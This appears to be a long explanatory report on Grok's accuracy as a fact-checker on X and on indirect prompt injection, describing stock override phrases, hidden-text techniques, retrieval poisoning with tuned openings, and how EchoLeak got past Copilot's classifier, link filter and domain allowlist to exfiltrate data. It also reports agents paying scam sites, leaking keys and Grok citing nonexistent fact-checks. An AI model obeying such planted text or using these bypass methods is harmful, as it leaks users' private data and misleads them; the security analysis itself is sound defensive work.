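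| | Earlier version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts rated by fact-checkers | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

Perplexity's rate in the earlier version was 57.7 percent. Both bots fell significantly short of the professionals in that version, but in the newer one Grok is 1.4 points behind. With 188 posts, sampling error could move either figure by roughly 7 points. The two Grok figures may also measure slightly different things, because Wack and Warren attribute the newer one to the model Grok-3 and don't say whether the verdicts came from Grok's public account.

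An agreement rate of 58 percent is more fairly judged against the rate at which professional fact-checkers agree with each other than against 100 percent. Many posts mix facts with opinion or leave out context, and professionals disagree about how to rate them, so a bot that gives one verdict per post could not match them all.

A bot that reached that rate would still not be as good as a panel of fact-checkers. Suppose three fact-checkers rate ten posts as true or false, and they all agree on five and split two to one on the rest. Two of them picked at random would agree 67 percent of the time. A bot that always gave the majority verdict would agree with a randomly picked fact-checker 83 percent of the time. A bot at 67 percent is about as good as one more fact-checker, and it may make worse mistakes than a person would.

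The bots also disagree with each other. In the earlier version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6 percent of the posts both had rated, and opposite ratings, one true and one false, to 13.6 percent. They disagreed more mildly on the remaining third or so.

Asking both Grok and Perplexity is an unreliable way to check a claim, because they can find the same bad sources. In June 2025, a false story spread that flight data showed China sending military aid to Iran by cargo plane. NewsGuard found that both bots' X accounts had confirmed it.

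A comparison with Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system, suggests that the bots miss many misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes, and X displays a note under a post if contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* cites a preprint in which the bots rated as true 21 to 28 percent of the posts that notes had deemed misleading. Some of these ratings may not be errors. Wack and Warren found that 37 percent of the displayed notes on posts Grok had judged true objected to framing, missing context or details without disputing the main claim.

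### Why Grok did better through the API

In the earlier version of the preprint, Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often through its API, which lets developers send text directly to the model, than through its public account. The agreement rate through the API did not differ significantly from the rate at which fact-checkers agreed with each other.

The reason is uncertain. Search may have helped. In an essay cited by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, the philosopher Dan Williams describes Grok's ratings as roughly matching the professionals' when it can search. The public bot also reads the surrounding thread and follows xAI's instructions about tone, which contributed to its antisemitic replies in July 2025. Timing could matter too, because the public bot often answers while a story is new, whereas a model that researchers question months later may find fact-checks that did not exist at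 the time. In that case, the API result would overstate how well Grok could do for users on X.

To find the cause, researchers could send new posts to the API on the day they appear, then add the thread and the public bot's instructions one at a time.

### Effects on readers

The bots' verdicts can change what people believe. Renault and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies.

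When told which model had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. On X, people who ask Grok for fact-checks are more likely to be Republicans, and people who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. Yet both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning accounts, as human fact-checkers had in earlier research.

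The same influence does harm when the verdict is wrong. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that people became less likely to believe true headlines that a model had labelled false.

Grok's replies often give readers little they can use to check its verdicts. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30 percent of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

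### One fake video and 312 answers

The Israel–Iran war of June 2025 was an early test of Grok on breaking news. For DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, researchers collected about 450,000 posts by Grok from 12 to 15 June and used GPT-4.1 to identify nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half of these dealt with misinformation and verification. The evidence of errors comes from particular cases the researchers examined more closely, since they did not score all 130,000 posts for accuracy.

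In the main case, an AI-generated video that appeared to show the ruins of Tel Aviv's airport drew more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and dared people to ask Grok. He then asked Grok himself, and its reply contradicted him. Other users tagged Grok under the video 353 times, and it answered 312 times.

Grok's answers conflicted, sometimes within the same minute. It denied that the airport had been destroyed, confirmed the damage, or blamed it on a Houthi missile that had hit the airport in May. It also placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and in some replies described captions reading "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only text in the video was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

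Before a Community Note appeared, 31 percent of Grok's answers confirmed the damage in Tel Aviv. If each answer independently had a 31 percent chance of confirming it, a user who asked five times would have an 84 percent chance of getting at least one confirmation. Real answers are not fully independent, but anyone who wanted Grok's endorsement could keep asking and post a screenshot of the answer they liked.

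### Why breaking news is the hard case

Martel, a researcher interviewed for *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, considers AI useful for myths that people have already debunked but is troubled that people rely on it for unfolding events. A search for an old vaccine myth finds years of rebuttals, but in the first hours after an attack, there may be only a few short news reports and many posts by people who were not there. This lack of reliable information is a data void that forms without anyone deliberately creating it.

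An article can be accurate about an event without showing whether a particular video of it is real. DFRLab describes a second fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok repeatedly called it apparently authentic, relying on current reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Iran really had attacked Israel, so the reports made the video seem plausible, but they were not evidence that it was real.

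Grok was still making such errors in 2026. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) lists false claims that Grok had confidently spread about the attack at Bondi Beach, the killing of Alex Pretti and American strikes on Iran. He advises against trusting a single Grok verdict on fast-moving news or images of conflict, although he thinks research shows that its verdicts may be right more often than wrong overall. Both views fit the evidence, since an average over all requests includes many easier claims.

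### Community Notes as a source and a rival

A Community Note under the airport video gave Grok the evidence it had lacked. The earliest screenshot of the note is from 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it at 2:40. Grok used the note 67 times to call the video inauthentic, though some replies still described the footage as real.

Grok can also give a note more weight than it deserves. *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*, an article on the debunking site ThatsNonsense, describes how Grok said that genuine protest footage from October 2025 was from 2017. Grok cited "multiple fact-checks" that did not exist and a proposed note that other contributors had not approved. Two days later, it gave the right date.

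Other AI systems write some of X's Community Notes. Eight automated accounts wrote 5 to 10 percent of the notes visible each day, according to a Tow Center analysis in Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that AI wrote about 18 percent of the notes rated helpful in early January 2026. Grok may therefore be repeating another model's judgment when it cites a note, although human contributors will have rated the note.

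Users who question a post on X usually turn to Grok before the post has a helpful Community Note. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 posts that called on Grok between March and May 2025, along with its replies, but did not measure whether the replies were accurate. Grok typically answered in under three minutes, while the first helpful note typically appeared 21 hours after the original post. Among posts that eventually got a helpful note, users had called on Grok first in 86 percent of cases. Only 4.9 percent of all the posts they asked about received any note.

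Community Notes were also scarce before the American midterm elections of November 2026. NewsGuard found that 93.1 percent of false claims about the elections had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) reported that NewsGuard had counted 382 appearances of 27 false claims across 12 platforms by 19 October for its *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker*, and that 55 percent of those appearances were on X. These figures do not measure how well Grok handled the claims.

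Grok can also reassure people that a true post is true, which Community Notes cannot do. X lets contributors write notes confirming a post but never displays them. In Wack and Warren's sample, contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on posts that users had asked Grok about. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51 percent true. Grok's verdicts could be wrong, but when the researchers had a Perplexity model check a sample, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. These rates are higher than the 52.6 percent agreement that Renault and colleagues found between the two bots, partly because they exclude Grok's mixed verdicts and claims that Perplexity could not resolve.

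The bots' speed may discourage Community Notes volunteers. According to Indicator, a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou compared the three months after Grok's launch on X with a projection from the three months before. Note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection. Other changes at X could have contributed to the decline. But if Grok draws people away from Community Notes, it weakens a source that improved its own answers.

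### Fact-checks written by people

Grok can also draw on professional fact-checkers, if they publish early enough. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* examined Grok's replies that mentioned Factnameh, the Persian-language fact-checking service that ASL19 runs. Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The count rose to 147 on the first day of the war and 214 on the second. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the total had reached 560 mentions in 17 languages.

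Many of the replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed 160 children and five staff. Some posts claimed that footage of the strike was old material from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh began checking within hours and traced key footage to the school, and Grok cited its findings to people who asked. The false claim in this case was that real footage was fake, so a bot trained simply to treat war videos as suspect would have got it wrong.

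ASL19 selected replies that named Factnameh, so its analysis does not measure how often Grok was right about the war, but it shows that a fact-check can reach people through Grok on the day of an event. Fact-checkers make this harder when they block AI crawlers from their websites. In a global survey that ASL19 cites, 14.6 percent of fact-checking organisations did so, and another 22.6 percent did not know whether they did.

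The best evidence on how much good sources help comes from the claim-labelling experiment led by Matthew DeVerna and described by the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. The researchers gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated over 18 years. The models had to predict which of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", each claim had received.

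They scored the models by macro F1. For each label, let *P* be the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct, and *R* the share of claims with that label that the model identified. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

and macro F1 is the plain average over the six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Random guessing would score about 0.17 if all six were equally common, so the models' 0.1 to 0.3 from memory was not much better than chance.

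Letting models reason at length before answering raised their scores by only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found relevant pages. The researchers then built a database of PolitiFact fact-check summaries and gave each model the summaries closest to the claim. This more than tripled scores on average, and the best model's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

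The 0.90 should be interpreted with care because the summaries came from the same fact-checks whose ratings the models had to predict. The models therefore had to find and understand an answer that a person had already worked out. This is useful because false claims often return, but it is much easier than investigating a new claim. The models were also scored only against PolitiFact's labels. Professional fact-checkers often disagree, so the same model would probably score lower against another organisation's ratings.

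For a company choosing sources, the results suggest that a publisher's reputation matters less than whether the page addresses the claim. Nearly 99 percent of the sources the search-enabled models cited were generally credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but the models' verdicts were still unreliable, so blocking bad websites would have changed little. A chatbot could instead search a collection of fact-checks first, and search the wider web only if nothing matched. Publishers can help by using ClaimReview, a standard way of marking up an article so that software can identify the claim and the verdict.

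On X, where readers already respond to Grok along party lines, whoever chose a fixed list of approved fact-checkers would face accusations of bias, however accurate the list was. The sources that the models cited leaned left overall, and the cause is unclear.

No collection would have covered the airport video in its first hours. Until someone has checked such a video, the best answer is usually that nobody knows yet, and Grok can give that answer. During the same war, a post seen more than four million times claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. The author had posted the same thing earlier as an April Fool's joke. DFRLab examined over 170 of Grok's replies about the claim and found that Grok consistently told users it could not verify it.

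## Hidden instructions on public web pages

Web pages can contain commands to chatbots as well as information. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found such commands on about eight in every million public web pages in October 2025. Website owners had written most of them, usually where human visitors would not see them. When the researchers had 13 models summarise a sample of the pages, the models followed the commands less than 2 percent of the time. More carefully designed attacks can succeed much more often.

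### How invisible text reaches a model

A web page is a file that mixes words with code. The code determines what a browser displays and in what colour, size and position. A chatbot usually receives the page through an extractor, a program that keeps the words and ignores how the page displays them. White text on a white background, or a paragraph that the code hides, therefore reaches the chatbot as ordinary text.

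In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes a small test on an AI system he runs at home. He published a fake council page about bin collections and added six instructions to AI readers, five of them invisible. The extractor dropped the two in a code comment and an image description but passed the other four to the model. Visitors saw a subscription price of £52, while the model also read a request to say that the subscription was free. Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, and each time the system gave the right price, pointed out the four instructions and ignored them.

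Documents have the same weakness. Microsoft Word can hide a passage from view, and *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) shows that two common extractors output such passages as normal text. Some extractors also drop visible footers, footnotes and text boxes, so a model may summarise a manual without the pressure limit printed in its footer. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) tested PDF files on several AI platforms and found that a given trick usually worked on a platform either almost every time or never, so an attacker could learn in a few tries what works there.

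Hidden text is also common for harmless reasons. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found it in 3.4 percent of 142.7 million GitHub bug reports, proposed changes and comments, after filtering out routine markers. That figure covers every kind of hidden text, so hidden text on a page is weak evidence of an attack.

### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 release, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). They collected known attack phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, and swapped in synonyms to make a list of 3,963 search phrases.

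The search produced 27,860 matches. Many were tutorials or news articles that quoted an attack, so the researchers grouped the matches and reviewed them, partly by rule and partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages. These pages belonged to only 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000.

The page count is a poor measure of how many people write such instructions, because a site owner can put the same line on every page. For example, the researchers found requests to tell a story about some subject on 1,463 pages, all from two hosts.

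About 81 percent of the instructions came from the site's own operator. Another 18 percent came from people who supplied content to someone else's site, such as a job advert or a marketplace listing. Less than 2 percent came from users' comments and posts, but the sample is from Common Crawl, which leaves out most social media, where users write nearly all the content.

To study motives, the researchers added 3,312 instructions from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They found these by searching for attack phrases, so the estimate of prevalence doesn't include them. The combined collection has 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts, and 95 percent of the instructions use one of 54 basic wordings.

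### Pranks, protests and promotion

The researchers grouped the instructions by purpose. The counts overlap because an instruction can have more than one.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the model | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a set phrase in the reply |
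| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Promotion | 1,521 | 139 | Treat this page as the authoritative source |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and protection as defensive, but the totals in the table imply that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts had instructions of both kinds. In one example, the site's owner instructs the model to return random numbers and claims that any company that trains on the site gives up its intellectual property. The owner seems to be protesting against AI companies that take the site's text, so truly hostile instructions are probably much rarer than the first row suggests.

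Other page owners want to know whether a visitor is human. Some employers add a line to a job advert telling AI assistants to begin the application with "I AM A BOT". Applicants use the same trick on employers, and the researchers found 48 instructions to rate a particular candidate highly.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a sweep of Common Crawl that found a similar mixture. Its researchers searched for common attack phrases, had Gemini judge whether each passage belonged on the page, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks that changed an assistant's tone, attempts to promote a business, and requests that AI systems stay away. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

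Some site owners use similar endless pages, known as tarpits, against the crawlers that collect training data. These do little to spoil that data because the filters that developers run on web text remove almost all tarpit pages, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026). A tarpit could still delay an assistant that opens it while a user waits.

Google also saw site owners ask AI tools to include useful context in summaries, which it considered benign. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), which contains many real attack examples, opens with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses. Such instructions can have the same wording as an attack, so a filter would have to judge their purpose.

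Khodayari and colleagues found 13 instructions that tried to steal data and 157 that tried to make a model run commands, for instance to delete files or a database. Together these make up only about 1 percent of the instructions in their collection.

### How often models obeyed

To test whether the instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 pages, each with a different instruction, and asked 13 models to summarise them. They supplied every page in four formats, making 5,200 trials, and read all the responses.

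| Format | Instruction obeyed | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Page code (HTML) | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The models followed the hidden instructions 81 times, or in 1.6 percent of trials, and the three smallest models accounted for 50 of those cases. With plain text, the small models followed them 8 percent of the time and the other groups 2.4 to 3.4 percent. The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed them in 5 of 800 trials across all formats.

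The researchers think plain text does worst because it removes the clues that an instruction was hidden, such as the page code that makes a block of text invisible. But the rates for page code and full responses are low partly because many of those files were too long for the models to process.

The rate for plain text may also be too low. More than half of the instructions in the collection were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page. Converting a page to plain text normally discards the headers, so models given plain text may never have received some of the 100 instructions.

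The two commercial models pointed out the hidden instruction in a quarter of their trials. In six cases across all the models, a model identified the instruction but still followed it, including one that switched to German as instructed.

These results cover a single task, summarisation. A model that obeys a hidden instruction to return random numbers produces a useless summary, but the models tested had no tools that could have let them do more harm. The researchers warn that an assistant with tools could be more or less susceptible.

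### The 32 percent increase

Google repeated its sweep on several releases of Common Crawl and reported that malicious instructions increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It counted attempted theft and destruction as malicious, but not pranks or promotion. At that rate, malicious instructions would roughly triple in a year.

But Google gave no absolute numbers. An increase of 32 percent could mean 25 pages becoming 33 or 25,000 becoming 33,000. Khodayari and colleagues' results suggest that the category was small, in which case one site owner could produce the whole increase by adding a line to every page. Common Crawl's contents also change between releases, and Google did not say in its post whether its researchers adjusted for that.

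Google describes the malicious instructions it found as unsophisticated. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and few used the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. Google still expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because hijacked AI systems can now do more for an attacker, and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

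### What security companies have found

Security companies have published more worrying examples. The three companies discussed here sell protection against such attacks, so they have a commercial interest in making the threat look serious. The pages they describe are real, but they chose which ones to report.

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found a fraudulent page selling military glasses that contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it as an advertisement. The scammers had hidden the text in several ways, repeated it in several languages and encoded parts of it for a script to decode after the page loaded. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an advertising checker in actual use. Unit 42 gave no totals for the attacks it had detected, but reported that the most common aims were to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6 percent)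 and to destroy data (14.2 percent).

A hidden command alone doesn't show whether its author was serious. Both Unit 42 and Forcepoint highlight a hidden comment that tells AI readers to send $5,000 through PayPal. In Forcepoint's April 2026 report, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani calls it a weapon meant for immediate use. It could also be a joke, because the PayPal account has the same name as one of the websites containing the comment, and a thief would be careless to leave that link. The report's ten cases also include a blogger who wanted AI summaries to credit him by name and repeat the word "cows".

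Sewani also argues that identical wording on unrelated sites points to organised attackers. Khodayari and colleagues found the same repetition but no evidence of coordination, and people copying a popular line from one another would produce the same pattern.

Zscaler reported the clearest criminal cases. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a site that imitated the documentation of a Python library. It told AI coding assistants that fixing an error required buying a $3 licence key, and explained how to pay in cryptocurrency. The scam also targeted human programmers. SC Media reports that Zscaler traced the site's author to a GitHub account with ten repositories connected to malicious sites, which sought small payments for things like market analyses.

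Zscaler built an AI agent and tested it on the site with 26 different models. Four models, including versions of Llama and Gemini, made the payment. A second site posed as DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for AI agents to rank it first. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake site to be legitimate, but no model did so when it could compare the site with the real one. The test shows that the scams could work on some models, but not that anyone has lost money to them.

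### Getting a planted page retrieved

A hidden instruction has no effect until a model reads it, so the people behind both scams first used search engine tricks to raise their sites in the search results. The fake DeBank site, for example, used keywords such as "DeBank Login".

In a system that searches by similarity of meaning, the instruction itself is an obstacle. A paragraph telling a model to ignore its user has little to do with travel expenses, so a question about travel expenses will not retrieve it. If the system passes the five closest documents to the model, a planted document gets through only when

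sim(*q*, planted document) > *s*₅,

where *q* is the user's question and *s*₅ is the similarity score of the fifth-closest honest document. This is why ordinary hostile text never got through in the tests by Chang and colleagues described earlier, while text with a short tuned opening nearly always did. The opening need not make sense to a person. A program tries thousands of short combinations of words, keeps those that bring the document closest to the question, and builds the next batch from the words they share.

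The attack is harder when the honest documents closely match the question. In a medical collection where the fifth-closest document scored about 0.64 on average, the attack always succeeded. In a large collection of web passages, the fifth-closest document averaged 0.75 for questions on which the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those on which it failed. A data void, meaning a subject with few good pages, therefore helps this kind of attacker just as it helps a propagandist, because a planted page needs a lower score to be retrieved.

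The attacker must also guess roughly what people will ask and which embedding model the system uses. Text tuned on a small model from the Qwen family worked against OpenAI's embedding model only 10 percent of the time. Text tuned on OpenAI's model reached the top five results in an average of 74 percent of cases across the eight embedding models.

Chang and colleagues then tested the whole path from an ordinary question to a harmful action. They gave an AI assistant the mailbox of a real employee at Enron, the collapsed energy company whose emails are public, and wrote ten questions the employee might ask. For each question, they planted one email in the mailbox. The assistant could search the mailbox, look up contacts, send messages and run programs. Unlike in many earlier experiments, nobody told it to open the planted email.

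With GPT-4o, emails with a tuned opening were among the top five results in at least 98 percent of runs. In 92 to 98 percent of runs, the assistant sent a message with a phishing link to all the user's contacts. It executed a hostile program in only 2 to 4 percent of runs.

That caution largely disappeared when several GPT-4o agents divided up the work. In 72 percent of trials, they ran a program that sent out the user's private access keys. The rate was 80 percent when the planted email also repeated the user's question. The researchers suggest that the agent running the program accepted another agent's request because it never received the email behind that request.

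GPT-4o is now an old model. An attacker can get an email into a mailbox just by sending it, which is easier than getting a page to the top of a commercial search engine.

### Why rare instructions can still matter

By a rough calculation, the average web page adds little to the risk. Suppose a chatbot reads five random pages for each answer, eight in every million pages contain hidden instructions, and the chatbot follows 4 percent of the instructions it reads, about the rate for plain text. It would then follow a hidden instruction in 1.6 of every million answers. A service that gave 100 million such answers a day would have about 160 cases a day, only one or two of which would involve attempted theft or destruction.

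Search engines favour popular websites, where Khodayari and colleagues found fewer instructions, so chatbots may encounter them by accident even less often than a random sample of pages would suggest. The average rate across pages doesn't measure the risk from a deliberate attack. Someone who asks an assistant to find the DeBank login page is at risk if the fake site is among the top results, however few other pages contain instructions. An attacker can also profit even if few attempts succeed, because a page costs little to publish and can stay online for years. Among the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an instruction then.

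The prevalence figure is also a minimum, since the search could find only phrases on its list. It would have missed most instructions in other languages, in images or in scrambled text. A site can show an instruction only to visitors that look like AI agents, in which case Common Crawl's copy would not contain it. Private mailboxes and pages behind a login are not in the archive.

Searching by phrase also affects what the instructions appear to have in common. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 percent of the instructions they found try to replace the model's task outright, but many of their search phrases were orders to do that. The search could easily miss subtler text, such as a statement to AI readers that the page is the only official site. The two largest sets of examples also differ on concealment. In Unit 42's data, 38 percent of the instructions were in plain view, whereas Khodayari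 and colleagues could confirm this for less than 2 percent of theirs.

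## Retrieved text that leaks data or plants phishing links

When Khodayari and colleagues had models summarise pages with hidden instructions, the worst result was a useless summary, because the models had no tools. An assistant that can also read a company's email can do much more damage. In 2025, security researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send confidential data to an outsider without anyone clicking anything. A year later, another team got ChatGPT to add a fake security alert to its summary of a web page. Both teams attacked real products, but only to demonstrate the flaws, and neither attack has any known victims.

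### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three things that together let an attacker steal data through an AI assistant:

- access to private data, such as emails, files or earlier conversations
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

The assistant that Chang and colleagues attacked through an Enron employee's mailbox could read text written by outsiders, access private data, and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the leak. If the assistant reads nothing that an outsider could have written, an attacker cannot give it instructions. If it has no access to private data, it may follow the attacker's instructions but has no private data to leak. If it cannot send data out, it may copy a password into its answer, but only the user will see it.

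This protection works even if the model doesn't notice the attack. In the earlier formula, which multiplies three chances, removing untrusted content makes the first chance zero, and removing the private data or any way to send it out makes the last one zero. But this only protects against leaks, because an assistant that cannot send anything out could still delete a file or give a false answer.

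A leak requires a way to send data out, and this condition is the easiest to overlook. A web address can include data as well as a destination, such as the search terms at the end of a shop's address. Anyone who runs a web server can read the full address of each request it receives. An assistant can therefore leak a secret by opening a page whose address contains it, or by showing a link with such an address that the user then clicks. It can also display an image whose address contains the secret, which the browser fetches without a click.

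A tool for opening web pages can thus meet two of the three conditions, since it brings in text written by strangers and can send data out. The third, access to private data, is met when the user connects a mailbox or a folder of documents. Even without such a connection, the conversation itself may contain private information.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's emails, files and chats. Outsiders cannot use it, but they can email the people who do. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, exploited this.

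The attack began with an email to an employee. Microsoft had trained a classifier to stop prompt injections before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the employee, with no mention of AI. A filter strict enough to catch this email might also block many legitimate requests.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email, but the attacker could not know what the employee would ask. The researchers therefore wrote a long message with sections on many ordinary office subjects, such as taking leave. Retrieval systems often split a long document into pieces and compare each piece with the question separately, which would give one email many chances to match. A routine question about leave could then bring the attacker's text into Copilot's context.

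Once there, the planted instructions made the model choose the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address belonging to the attacker. Two more safeguards should have kept that address from doing any harm. Copilot's filter removed outside links from its answers but missed some ways of writing them. The researchers used this gap to insert an image whose address the employee's browser would request automatically.

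The browser loaded images only from domains that Microsoft had approved, but one of those domains hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside URLs on request. The browser contacted that service, which forwarded the request, including the secret, to the attacker's server.

The researchers also planted an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer would not cite it. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack, Reddy and Gujral (2025) write that the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

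"Zero-click" in Ravia's title means the employee did not have to open an attachment or follow a link. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email. The attack could take anything in the model's context at that point, including the conversation so far and any documents Copilot had fetched. That is less than everything the employee could open, but it might well include the confidential file they were asking about.

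Microsoft had weakened two of the three conditions but removed neither. The classifier reduced the amount of hostile text that reached the model, and the link filter and the list of approved domains limited the ways data could leave. Each defense had a gap, and the researchers needed only one attack that got past all three.

### The severity of EchoLeak and its known harm

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores reflect how serious the flaw would be if somebody exploited it, not actual damage.

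Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft published an advisory on 11 June.

No attacker is known to have used EchoLeak against a customer. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, while Reddy and Gujral report only that there was no evidence of real attacks. The difference matters because a victim would have had little to notice, and the flaw stayed open for about four months after Microsoft learned of it. But the stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's own Teams service, so the company may have had records to check.

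Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection weaponised to take data from an AI product in actual use, though the attackers were researchers testing the product. Willison (2025) considered the attack less new, calling it an extended variant of leaks already found in a dozen products. Many of those leaks required the user to click a link, whereas EchoLeak needed no click and also got past several defences that companies consider good practice.

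### Similar leaks in other products

Microsoft closed the particular route that Aim Labs had found, but AI office assistants are useful largely because they meet the three conditions. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research mode when connected to Gmail. An email with hidden instructions made the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and visit a web address containing what it found. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

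In ShadowLeak, the research agent sent the request from OpenAI's servers, so a rule in the user's browser, like Microsoft's list of approved image domains, would not have stopped it. The user's company might not have seen any sign of the leak on its own computers either.

Copilot had another such flaw in 2026. The Next Web reports that Varonis Threat Labs, a security research group, chained three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search to steal emails, calendar entries and files. The attack, called SearchLeak, needed one click on a link to a genuine microsoft.com address, which cautious employees and link filters would be unlikely to reject. Microsoft rated the flaw critical.

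### How often models leak a secret

EchoLeak proved that one product could leak data, but it didn't show how models differ. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) compared 28 models in the same simple setting. The team included researchers from the company Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg.

The researchers built an agent with two tools. One searched a fictional company's internal documents, which included a secret about "Project Alpha", and the other fetched text from websites. A user asked the agent to summarise a blog post in which the researchers had hidden instructions as white text on a white background. If the model obeyed, it looked up the secret, put it into a web address and requested that address with the same tool it had used to read the post. The attack succeeded if the secret reached the researchers'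 server.

The researchers wrote the instructions in 89 ways and made 12 versions of each, including the unaltered original. Some versions were longer or shorter, one was in Hindi, and others disguised the text with codes, emoji or invisible characters. They tested each model once on each of the 1,068 versions. This table gives results for 11 of the models. A number followed by B at the end of a name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

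| Model | Attempts that leaked the secret |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% |
| Hermes 4 70B | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0% |

Fifteen of the 28 models leaked the secret in less than 2 percent of attempts, and six of those never leaked it. The average across all 28 was 7.5 percent, but Grok 4 accounted for about a third of the successful attacks.

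Model size did not predict resistance. The larger Hermes 4 model leaked far less often than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen3 model leaked more often than its smaller counterpart. Rall and colleagues conclude that safeguards and training matter more than size. They attribute the low leak rates of OpenAI's models to training that teaches them to rank instructions by source. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the training, so it cannot confirm the cause. The researchers also recorded only whether the secret arrived, so some models may have failed to leak it because they could not carry out all the steps.

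Every disguise made the instructions less effective than the plain versions, which worked more than 12 percent of the time on average. Base64, an encoding that had worked well in earlier research, no longer worked. Disguises may still help an attacker get past a separate filter, but this agent had none. Several of the most successful wordings had been public since at least 2023, which the researchers take as a sign that developers do not systematically train models on known attacks.

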